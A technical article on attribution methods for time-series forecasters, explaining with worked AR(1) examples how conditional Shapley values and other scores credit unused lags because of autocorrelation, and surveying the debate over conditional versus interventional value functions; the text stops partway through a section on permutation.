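# Faithfulness of Feature Attributions in Time-Series Models: How Autocorrelation Misleads Importance Scores

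## Lagged inputs, autocorrelation and what a faithful attribution is

A feature attribution scores each input of a trained model by its contribution to the model's output. Analysts use these scores to check models that forecast electricity demand, prices or the weather, or that detect failing machines from sensor data. Many of these models are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can tell from their parameters how they produced a particular output. In time series, the inputs are often past values of the same series, and neighbouring values resemble each other, so a score can look sensible without reflecting what the model uses.

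### Windows, lags and autocorrelation

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity, usually at regular intervals. A forecasting model receives the most recent stretch of the series, called the window, and outputs an estimate of the next value. A classifier receives a window and outputs a label, such as "fault" or "no fault". Each past value in the window is a lag: lag 1 is the most recent value, lag 2 the one before it. With p lags, the forecast is

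$$\hat{y}_t = f(y_{t-1}, y_{t-2}, \ldots, y_{t-p}).$$

*Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, 2026) studies forecasters whose only inputs are lags. Models used in practice often add other inputs, such as temperature or the day of the week.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own past values, and the autocorrelation function (ACF) gives it for each lag. Penn State's course notes *Time Series Basics* compute it for the yearly number of earthquakes above magnitude 7 over 99 years. The correlation is 0.54 at a lag of one year, 0.42 at two years and 0.40 at three, and it falls to 0.06 by eight. The calculation assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and correlation at each lag stay the same over time.

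The simplest autocorrelated series is the AR(1) process, in which each value is ρ times the previous value plus fresh noise:

$$y_t = \rho\, y_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad |\rho| < 1.$$

In the mean-zero equation $y_t = \rho y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, multiplying both sides by $y_{t-k}$ and averaging gives the covariance between values $k$ steps apart. The noise term vanishes because new noise is unrelated to earlier values, so the covariance at lag $k$ is $\rho$ times the covariance at lag $k-1$. Repeating this step down to lag zero and dividing by the variance gives a correlation of $\rho^k$. With $\rho = 0.9$, the correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 at the first three lags, 0.35 at lag 10 and 0.08 at lag 24. The first ten lags therefore all correlate with the next value at about 0.35 or more, even though only the first appears in the equation.

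NIST's *Partial Autocorrelation Plot*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines partial autocorrelation at lag k as the autocorrelation that lags 1 through k − 1 do not account for. It can be computed by regressing $y_t$ and $y_{t-k}$ on the values between them and correlating the residuals, as described in the University of Toronto lecture notes *Partial Autocorrelation Function, PACF*. In an AR(1) process, regressing $y_t$ on lag 1 leaves only the noise $w_t$, which is unrelated to lag 2, so the partial autocorrelation at lag 2 is zero. With autocorrelations of 0.9 at lag 1 and 0.81 at lag 2, the formula gives the same result: (0.81 − 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0. For the earthquake counts, it gives about 0.18, compared with a plain autocorrelation of 0.42. This falls within NIST's approximate 95% band of ±0.20 for 99 observations, so the correlation between counts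 two years apart may come entirely from the correlation between consecutive years.

Both functions describe a series without involving a model. Cardenas and colleagues point out that neither was designed to explain black-box forecasters, which is why people use attribution methods.

### How the main attribution methods compute a score

Suppose a toy model has a window of two lags and forecasts 0.9 × lag 1, which is the best possible forecast for the AR(1) process above. Lag 2 is an unused lag, because changing its value doesn't change the forecast. If lag 1 is 2 and lag 2 is 1, the forecast is 1.8.

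**Gradients.** The score is the derivative of the output with respect to the input at each time step. Here the scores are 0.9 and 0. A common variant multiplies the derivative by the input's value, which yields 1.8 and 0. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for this variant.

**Integrated gradients.** A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes around one window. If a model's output is min(x, 1) and x is 2, the gradient is zero, although x is the only input. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline window, often all zeros, to the actual window, and multiplies each input's average by that input's change from the baseline. For min(x, 1), the average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole output. In the toy model the scores are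 again 1.8 and 0.

**Occlusion** replaces an input with a neutral value, such as zero or the series mean, and records how much the output changes. With zero as the replacement, the toy scores are again 1.8 and 0.

**Permutation** scores a model over a whole data set. It shuffles the values of a single lag across all the windows, reruns the model and measures how much the error grows. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, according to *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for such measures. If the AR(1) series has variance 1, shuffling lag 1 raises the toy model's mean squared error from 0.19 to 1.81, and shuffling lag 2 leaves it unchanged. A conditional variant draws replacement values that fit the other inputs.

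**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where N is the set of all p inputs. In words: reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when input i arrives, and average that change over every possible order of arrival. The averaging matters when inputs work together. Take a model that multiplies lag 1 by lag 2, with the values 2 and 1, and let unknown inputs count as zero. Occlusion gives each lag a score of 2, though the output is only 2 in total. Under the Shapley formula whichever lag arrives second gets the full 2, and the average over the two orders is 1 each. SHAP, the most widely used family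 of tools for such scores, rests on this formula.

The formula does not specify v(S) when part of the window is missing. A conditional Shapley value averages over the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones, while an interventional Shapley value draws them independently of the known ones. Choosing a baseline or replacement value also requires an assumption about the missing inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

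### Three questions behind one importance plot

Some of that disagreement arises because people want different things from a score. Readers can interpret the tall bars in a plot with one bar per lag in at least three ways: as the inputs the model uses, as the inputs that carry information about the target, or as the past events that cause future ones. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish these by defining an irrelevant input for each. An input is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it. It is statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the target, either on its own or given all the other inputs. It is causally irrelevant if intervening to change its value would leave the distribution of the target unchanged.

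The AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9 shows how much the answers can differ. Model A is the toy model, which predicts 0.9 × lag 1. Model B predicts 0.81 × lag 2, which is a reasonable forecast when the latest reading arrives too late to use. Its mean squared error is 0.34, compared with 0.19 for model A.

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A uses it | yes | no |
| Model B uses it | no | yes |
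| Correlation with the target | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with the target once the other lag is known | 0.67 | 0 |
| Rise in the target if an outside force raises the lag by 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The last row assumes that the AR(1) equation is the real mechanism, so that a change at lag 2 affects the target through lag 1. Only the first two rows depend on the model. Replacing model A with model B reverses the correct answer about what the model uses, but the answers about information and causes stay the same.

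"Carries information" can mean two things here, because lag 2 in the middle rows is highly informative on its own but adds nothing once lag 1 is known. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, that no importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at once.

Raskutti and colleagues find conditions under which the readings coincide. Use and conditional information pick out the same inputs if, among other things, the target equals the model's output exactly and the other inputs do not determine the value of the input being scored. Forecasts fail the first of these conditions because the next value always contains some noise. Correlation and causal effect coincide when the input's value is assigned at random, which is not the case for yesterday's electricity demand. Yesterday's demand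 at 6 p.m. resembles today's mostly because people come home at the same hour on both days; a power cut yesterday evening would have had little effect on today's demand. A model fitted for accuracy will still use the association. *Feature salience* (2026) describes machine-learning models as generally unable to distinguish causal from confounded associations, and leaves that judgement to people who know the domain.

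Which question matters depends on who is asking. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's particular model responds to, with a cancer biologist, who cares about the genes and very little about the model. A grid engineer who wants to know what will happen when a meter stops transmitting is in the applicant's position, because the answer depends on the particular model. If the latest reading freezes, model A goes wrong at once, while model B is unaffected for another hour.

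### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful when it correctly shows which inputs the model uses and how much it uses each one. Whether the model uses an input can be tested precisely, at least in principle, because an unused lag should score zero. But an input that the model does use can also score zero at some points. For example, the gradient of min(x, 1) is zero at x = 2, although the function depends on x when x is below 1. How much the model uses an input is less well defined. In the toy model, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.62 are all defensible scores for lag 1, but they measure different things; 1.62 is the increase in error when lag 1 is permuted.

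An attribution is plausible when it looks right to a person who knows the subject. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness for language-processing models. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. In one of their examples, an invented system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached those answers.

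Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the right standard for time series too, but *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) sets a stricter one, which would require an explanation to recover the whole graph of dependencies that a model has learned. Under any standard the evidence is indirect, because researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

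In electricity forecasting, a plausible attribution is easily mistaken for a faithful one. Suppose a model forecasts the next hour's demand from the last 48 hours, and its importance plot has a tall bar at lag 1, bars that shrink as the values get older, and a second rise around lag 24. An engineer will find this convincing, because processes that need electricity often run for several hours, as *Price elasticity of electricity demand* (2023) observes, and demand follows a daily and weekly rhythm. *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT's SCENT Region* (2025), on part of the Texas grid, interprets its scores this way. It lists the load 24 hours earlier among its top SHAP features and explains that this feature captures daily seasonality; the load 168 hours earlier does the same for the week.

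But the engineer could have drawn nearly the same curve without any model, because it has the shape of demand's autocorrelation function (ACF). In the data of *Learning for Interval Prediction of Electricity Demand* (2023), demand is correlated with its value at the same interval of the previous day, while the partial autocorrelations point to the two most recent values. A forecaster built on the partial autocorrelations might use only lags 1 and 2, and another might just repeat the value from 24 hours ago. A faithful plot would show two bars at the left edge for the first and a single bar at lag 24 for the second. An attribution method whose scores reflect the data's correlations could give both of them the smooth curve with the second rise. That curve might be correct for a large network that does use the whole window, so its resemblance to the ACF is poor evidence of whether the attribution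 is faithful.

Real load forecasters differ in which inputs they use. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applied SHAP to two large pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. Past load accounted for 89% and 87% of the total importance. The scores also suggest that TabPFN-TS uses a holiday input to lower its Sunday forecasts, whereas Chronos-2 picks up the weekly pattern from past load. Either approach would make sense to an expert. The paper concludes that the models' use of such extra inputs agrees with domain knowledge, which is a finding about plausibility. The choice of explainer also affects the scores. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025), two alternative explainers gave past load much less importance than the paper's own method did, and gave more to the hour and the day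 of the week. An engineer would expect all of these inputs to matter.

Plausibility can also affect which methods people use. Ewald and colleagues describe a study in which practitioners chose among explanation methods largely on superficial grounds, such as whether the output matched their prior intuition. If forecasters choose the same way, they will favour methods that reproduce the autocorrelation function, regardless of which inputs the model uses.

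A better check looks for a lag where the model's use of the input should differ from the input's correlation with the output. Cardenas and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depends on lag 1 (coefficient 0.4) and lag 3 (coefficient −0.5), trained a recurrent neural network on windows of nine lags, and scored the lags with two measures of their own. Lags 1 and 3 scored well above the rest. They single out lag 2 as the interesting case because its coefficient is zero, but it is a weak test. The coefficients imply an autocorrelation of only −0.04 at that lag, so a score that merely copied the autocorrelation would also be close to zero. Lag 4 is a stronger test because its coefficient is zero but its autocorrelation is −0.42, about the same size as lag 1's. Its score was still well below those of lags 1 and 3, which is decent evidence that the measures do more than reproduce the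 autocorrelation. However, this compares the scores with the process that generated the series, which the trained network may not have learned exactly.

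## How an unused lag receives credit from its neighbours

A Shapley value can show a smoothly fading memory in a model that reads a single lag. This happens when the calculation fills in missing lags with values that fit the known ones. Conditional and interventional Shapley values differ only in v(S), the model's output when only the lags in the set S are known. The conditional value function is:

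$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The interventional value function is:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here x is the window whose forecast we want to explain, X is a random window from the same series, and $\bar S$ is the set of lags outside S. In the interventional version, the missing lags stay correlated with each other but not with the known lags. Some papers call the conditional version "observational" and the interventional version "marginal". Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions match only when the inputs are independent, which the lags of an autocorrelated series are not.

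### A model that reads one of two lags

Suppose a model outputs lag 1 of an AR(1) series with mean 0, variance 1 and ρ = 0.9, and ignores lag 2. When both lags equal 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0, and the two lags' scores must add up to the difference between these outputs, which is 1.

The conditional calculation needs the expected output for each of the four combinations of known lags. With no lag known, the expected output is 0. With lag 1 known, it is 1, whether or not lag 2 is also known. With only lag 2 known, it is 0.9, because in the AR(1) equation lag 1 equals 0.9 times lag 2 plus noise that averages zero.

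There are two orders in which to reveal the lags. If lag 1 comes first, it moves the expected output from 0 to 1, and lag 2 adds nothing. If lag 2 comes first, it moves the expected output from 0 to 0.9, and lag 1 adds only the remaining 0.1. The averages are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.1) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 0.9) = 0.45.$$

The interventional calculation changes one of the four numbers, the expected output when only lag 2 is known. It draws lag 1 independently of lag 2, so knowing lag 2 leaves the expected output at 0. Lag 1 then contributes 1 in both orders and lag 2 contributes 0, so their scores are 1 and 0.

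So the conditional calculation gives nearly half the credit to an input that has no effect on the output. The scores also depend on that input's value. If lag 2 were 0.5 instead of 1, the model would still output 1, but the conditional scores would be 0.775 and 0.225.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general conditional formula for a linear model with two standardised inputs, coefficients β₁ and β₂, and correlation ρ:

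$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1).$$

The terms with ρ/2 move credit between the inputs. The formula makes it easy to compare the two forecasters from the background section: model A, which predicts 0.9 × lag 1, and model B, which predicts 0.81 × lag 2. With both lags equal to 1 and normally distributed noise, the scores are:

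| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, interventional | 0.900 | 0 |
| Model A, conditional | 0.495 | 0.405 |
| Model B, interventional | 0 | 0.810 |
| Model B, conditional | 0.364 | 0.446 |

The two models share no inputs. The interventional scores show this clearly, but the conditional scores make the models look similar, as if both used the whole window.

### Three lags and a memory that isn't there

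With a third lag, the scores start to look like a curve. The model still outputs lag 1, and all three lags equal 1. The conditional value function depends only on the most recent lag that is known, because in an AR(1) process older values add nothing once a newer one is available:

| Known lags | Expected output |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| any set that includes lag 1 | 1 |
| lag 2, or lags 2 and 3 | 0.9 |
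| lag 3 only | 0.81 |

For three inputs, the Shapley formula gives weight ⅓ to an input's contribution when it arrives first, ⅓ when it arrives last, and ⅙ to each of the two cases in which it arrives second. Starting with the case in which the lag arrives first:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1 - 0.9) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1 - 0.81) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - 0.9) = 0.415$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.9 - 0.81) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - 1) = 0.315$$

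$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.81) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.9 - 0.9) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - 1) = 0.270$$

The model uses only the latest value, so the interventional scores are 1, 0 and 0. An analyst who saw only the conditional scores would probably conclude that the model gives the most weight to recent values and gradually less to older ones.

Dividing the output of 1 into three slices gives the same numbers more quickly and shows where the profile comes from. Any of the three lags can supply the slice from 0 to 0.81, and whichever is added first gets the credit, so on average each gets a third of it, or 0.27. Only lags 1 and 2 can supply the slice from 0.81 to 0.9, so they average 0.045 each. Only lag 1 can supply the last 0.1. The totals are 0.415 for lag 1, 0.315 for lag 2 and 0.27 for lag 3.

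The boundaries of the slices are 1, ρ and ρ², the first three values of the series' autocorrelation function. If ρ were 0.5, the same model would get scores of 0.71, 0.21 and 0.08, and if ρ were 0 it would get 1, 0 and 0. The model determines only that the scores peak at lag 1, while the data determine how quickly they fall after that.

A longer window shifts more of the credit to unused lags. With 24 lags and ρ = 0.9, lag 1, the only lag the model uses, receives 26% of the credit, lag 2 receives 16% and lag 3 receives 11%. Together, the 23 unused lags receive 74%.

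Whether a published plot shows this effect depends on the software, because a plot labelled "SHAP" could contain either conditional or interventional values. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined its scores with conditional expectations. But their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, draws the missing inputs independently of the known ones, so it estimates the interventional value, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, originally estimated conditional expectations from the training samples that reach each leaf of a tree, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it was not set up to credit variables that the trees never use. The fading curve above therefore comes from tools that explicitly model the correlations between inputs.

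### Formulas for linear and autoregressive models

For a linear model with coefficients β and input means μ, Chen and colleagues give the interventional value as

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i).$$

Each input's score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and correlations play no part. The conditional value averages over all M! orders R in which the M inputs can arrive. Write $B_R$ for the set of inputs that arrive before input i, and m(S) for the list of all M inputs' expected values when those in S are known. Then

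$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \beta\,\bigl[m(B_R \cup \{i\}) - m(B_R)\bigr].$$

The whole coefficient vector β appears here, because learning input i changes the expected values of all the missing inputs, and each of those may have a coefficient. That is how an input with a zero coefficient gets a score. If the inputs are normally distributed, the expected value of a missing input j is

$$m_j(S) = \mu_j + \sum_{k \in S} w_{jk}\,(x_k - \mu_k),$$

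where the weights w are the coefficients from a linear regression of input j on the known inputs. Each subset of known inputs needs its own weights, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra lag. A 48-hour window has about 280 trillion. Chen and colleagues rearrange the sum so that the expensive part doesn't depend on the particular window. They can then compute it once, or estimate it from a sample of orders, and reuse it for every forecast.

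They also simulated a model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3 on three normally distributed inputs, and explained its prediction when all three inputs equal 1. With independent inputs, both kinds of value are 1, 2 and 3. When inputs are correlated, the conditional values split the credit between them. If the second and third inputs have a correlation of 0.9, Rozenfeld's formula gives them conditional values of 2.45 and 2.55. The third input's coefficient is 50% larger than the second's, but its conditional value is only 4% larger.

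Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, derive Shapley values for the standard statistical forecasting models. For an autoregressive model, in which the forecast is a weighted sum of lags, the score of the lag w steps back is

$$\phi_w = \beta_w\,(y_{t-w} - y^{*}_{t-w}),$$

where y* is the value that stands in for the lag when it is masked. The proof is short. Revealing a lag replaces y* with the real value, and in a weighted sum this changes the forecast by the same amount whatever the other lags are. Every order of arrival gives the same contribution, so there is nothing to average.

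If the mask is the series mean, this is the interventional formula again, and an unused lag scores zero. Cardenas and colleagues simulate a series with coefficients of 0.4 at lag 1 and −0.5 at lag 3. For a model with exactly those coefficients and a window of ones, the first four lags would score 0.4, 0, −0.5 and 0, even though the autocorrelation at lag 4 is −0.42.

The choice of mask still strongly affects the scores. Suppose demand averages 30 gigawatts, the latest reading is 32, and lag 1 has a coefficient of 0.9. Lag 1 then scores 1.8 if the mask is the mean and 28.8 if the mask is zero. Villani and colleagues use a zero mask in their experiments.

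The paper's formulas for moving-average models, which forecast from past noise terms, look unreliable. The derivation replaces each noise term with the difference between two consecutive values of the series, which is a different quantity in a moving-average process. It would be safer to rewrite such a model as an autoregression with many lags, where possible, and apply the autoregressive formula. The paper also acknowledges that its adaptation of KernelSHAP assumes independent inputs, although autocorrelation is common in time series.

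### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues ran three experiments to show what the choice of value function does in practice. None used a forecasting model, but all had correlated inputs.

A linear model was trained on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional Shapley values gave BMI no importance. Conditional Shapley values, computed for the four inputs and BMI, gave BMI a share of the credit and reduced the relative importance of the other features. BMI is correlated with the features the model uses, presumably waist circumference above all.

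BMI was not an input to the model in this example. A conditional calculation can credit any quantity that correlates with the inputs, so a plot for a forecaster that receives 24 lags could show 48 bars, all above zero, with half of them for lags the model never receives. Chen and colleagues say this can help reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded. They add that simpler checks, such as a correlation analysis, can also find inputs that stand in for the attribute.

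In the loan experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their means in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The design almost guarantees this, because setting a feature to its mean in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly −βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the interventional score with its sign reversed. The experiment therefore illustrates what interventional values measure, but shouldn't count as independent evidence that they are better. It also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing the others.

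Conditional Shapley values did better in the gene experiment. Chen and colleagues used real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value. The conditional ranking contained more of the 40 genes at every list length. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, which can include the gene that affects the response. Conditional values give some credit back to the dropped genes.

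Chen and colleagues got the same benefit without conditional values by fitting an elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight across correlated inputs. Its interventional values recovered more of the 40 genes than the lasso's did. The researchers describe the two solutions as similarly effective, but fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours.

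### The dispute over value functions

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the main case for interventional values. It distinguishes real-world quantities from the numbers that enter the model. Janzing and colleagues argue that the model's inputs cause its output, however yesterday's demand relates to today's, so an input's effect should be measured by setting that input and leaving the others alone. In their example, which is simpler than the AR(1) case, two binary inputs are always equal and the model returns the first. Conditional values split the credit evenly between them, even though the model ignores the second.

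Lag 2 can receive credit even though a Shapley axiom gives zero to any player who never contributes, because the axiom applies to the value function v and not to the model f. Lag 2 contributes nothing to f, but it raises the conditional v from 0 to 0.9. Janzing and colleagues give this explanation, as do Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Sundararajan and Najmi want the axiom to hold for the model itself, so that an input the model never uses has to score zero, a requirement they call Dummy. Interventional values always satisfy it, since replacing an unused lag with a random draw can't change the output.

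Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model used three of the ten features, but the conditional values were also nonzero for the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about fairness audits in particular, where a nonzero score could lead someone to believe that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue instead that v(S) should be the best estimate of the model's output given what is known, and the conditional expectation is the estimate with the smallest squared error. A person who knows lag 2 and guesses 0 for the model's output is ignoring useful information. They also regard KernelSHAP's independence assumption as a crude approximation that can produce badly wrong explanations. In one of their mortgage examples,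 KernelSHAP attributed the largest decrease in predicted default risk to a group of account features, while their conditional method attributed the largest increase to the same group. Yet when discussing the axioms, they call it very odd to give a nonzero score to a feature with no influence on the prediction, which is what conditional values do with lag 2.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional score for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional scores remained similar for both networks. They conclude that interventional values can hide a bias that is still there. This argument is strong if the question is whether men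 and women get different predictions, but weaker if the question is which inputs the network uses, because the fine-tuned network may have stopped using sex and picked up the same information from marital status or occupation.

Published simulations show that each method estimates its own target well, but they can't show which target is right. Janzing and colleagues tested interventional and conditional values on linear models and measured the error against βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the interventional formula. The interventional values had the smaller error. Aas and colleagues measured the error against exact conditional values, and KernelSHAP was less accurate than all the conditional methods once the correlation between inputs exceeded 0.05.

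Kumar and colleagues think that interventional and conditional values both have serious faults, and describe the choice between them as a catch-22. Interventional values require running the model on windows that the series would never produce. Conditional values require a model of how all the inputs relate to one another, and they depend on which inputs the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show that counting a copy of a variable as a separate input changes the scores of all the others, even though the predictions stay the same. The lag calculations have the same problem. Lag 1 scored 0.55 in a window of two, 0.415 in a window of three and 0.26 in a window of 24, although the model was identical each time.

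Estimating the conditional distribution is also difficult. The obvious approach is to average over past windows that match the known lags, but with continuous measurements there may be no other window with exactly the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every input then gets an equal score, whatever the model does. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

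Chen and colleagues hold that neither value is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" and suit the loan applicant, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit the biologist. Not everyone accepts this view. Rozenfeld calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as the standard and doesn't consider the alternative. But Chen and colleagues seem to be right that much of the disagreement is about which question to ask.

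### Which question each value answers

Interventional values show which inputs the model uses, so they are the natural choice for a faithful attribution. An unused lag always scores zero, but a lag that the model uses can also score zero in a particular window, for example when it equals its mean. An analyst should therefore look at many windows before concluding that a model ignores a lag.

Conditional values measure how much learning a lag improves a guess at the model's output. They reflect how informative the lag is about the target only if the model is good. Frye and colleagues show that for an optimal model, v(S) becomes the best prediction of the target from the inputs in S. Model A is optimal for the AR(1) series, and its conditional value for lag 2 alone, 0.81, is the best forecast from lag 2. For a badly fitted model, the scores measure how informative the lags are about a bad forecast.

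Even for an optimal model, conditional values mix the two senses of "carries information" from the background section. In model A, lag 2's conditional score of 0.405 is the average of what it contributes on its own, 0.81, and what it adds once lag 1 is known, 0. *MinShap* (2026) illustrates this with a chain of three variables in which only the last acts directly on the target. The first two are redundant once the last is known, but can still have positive Shapley values. The paper therefore treats Shapley values as insufficient for choosing which inputs to keep. A forecaster who wants to shorten the window would do better to check the partial autocorrelations or refit the model without the older lags.

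Neither value measures causal effects in the world. The name "interventional" is misleading here because the intervention changes only the model's inputs. In Model B, lag 1 has an interventional score of zero, although an outside force that raised lag 1 by 1 would raise the next value of the series by 0.9. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "causal" for a separate kind of score, which accounts for the real relations between the inputs and requires knowing them.

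Rozenfeld also objects to conditional values on causal grounds. He shows that with two inputs, the conditional score is the average of the scores under two causal assumptions, one that lag 1 influences lag 2 and the other that lag 2 influences lag 1. In a time series, the first is impossible because lag 1 occurs after lag 2.

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep the conditional value function but average only over orders that fit what is known about causes, for instance those in which older values always arrive before newer ones. This gives up the symmetry axiom, which treats equally informative inputs alike. In the three-lag example, only one order remains: lag 3 arrives first and gets 0.81, lag 2 gets 0.09, and lag 1, the only lag the model reads, gets the last 0.10. Lag 3 gets the most credit because it is the oldest lag in the window. If the window included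 a fourth lag, lag 4 would get 0.73 and lag 3 would drop to 0.08.

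## What happens when one time step is changed and the rest are not

Interventional Shapley values give an unused lag a score of zero, but computing them means running the model on windows that combine values from different moments. Occlusion and permutation do this too. These windows are often off-distribution, meaning the real series would never produce them, and the model's output on them may reflect behaviour that its training data never constrained.

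### Jumps that the series never makes

In the AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9 and variance 1, neighbouring values stay close together. The difference between them has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}) = 1 + 1 - 2(0.9) = 0.2.$$

Permuting lag 2 removes its correlation with lag 1, so the last term becomes zero and the variance rises to 2. About a third of the permuted windows then contain a jump of more than 1.34, three times the usual standard deviation, compared with only 0.3% of real windows.

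Whether this matters depends on the model. Model A predicts 0.9 × lag 1, so changing lag 2 doesn't affect its prediction. But suppose a fault detector raises an alarm whenever two neighbouring readings differ by more than 1.5. It raises an alarm on about 0.08% of real windows, but on 29% of windows when lag 2 is permuted. A permutation score would make lag 2 look like a major influence on the detector, even though its output hardly ever changes on real data.

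Other replacement values distort the window in other ways. Besides zero and the mean, *ShapeX* (2025) lists noise as a possible baseline. *CoLaX* (2026) instead draws a straight line between the neighbouring values, to avoid artificial spikes where a masked segment begins and ends. For a change at lag 2 in a three-lag window, the AR(1) process gives these variances:

| Value at lag 2 | Lag 1 − lag 2 | Lag 1 − 2 × lag 2 + lag 3 |
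| --- | --- | --- |
| Real value | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Zero (the mean) | 1 | 3.62 |
| Permuted value | 2 | 7.62 |
| Average of lags 1 and 3 | 0.095 | 0 |

The last column measures how sharply the series bends at lag 2. Interpolation removes the spike but leaves the window too smooth. One smooth point is not unusual, but a straight line across ten steps of a noisy series is as unrealistic as a spike and would change the output of a model that uses volatility.

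*PAX-TS* (2025) shifts the chosen step and its neighbours together, with a weight that falls off smoothly on either side. The shifted series looks more natural, but the change in output can no longer be attributed to a single lag. With a width of 2 and a softness of 1, a shift centred on lag 2 also moves lag 1, with a weight of exp(−1/4) = 0.78. A model that uses only lag 1 would respond strongly, and the method would attribute that response to lag 2.

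A Shapley calculation creates many jumps at once. In a 24-lag window, if the number of known lags is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 and those lags are chosen at random, a known lag is next to a drawn one in about eight places on average. Interventional values at least keep the missing lags consistent with each other, whereas the joint-marginal variant draws each one separately. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless rated the joint-marginal variant the clearest.

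### How trained models respond to altered inputs

Permutation works well for linear models. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that an input's expected permutation score in a least-squares fit depends only on its coefficient and spread, so correlation between inputs does not affect the score.

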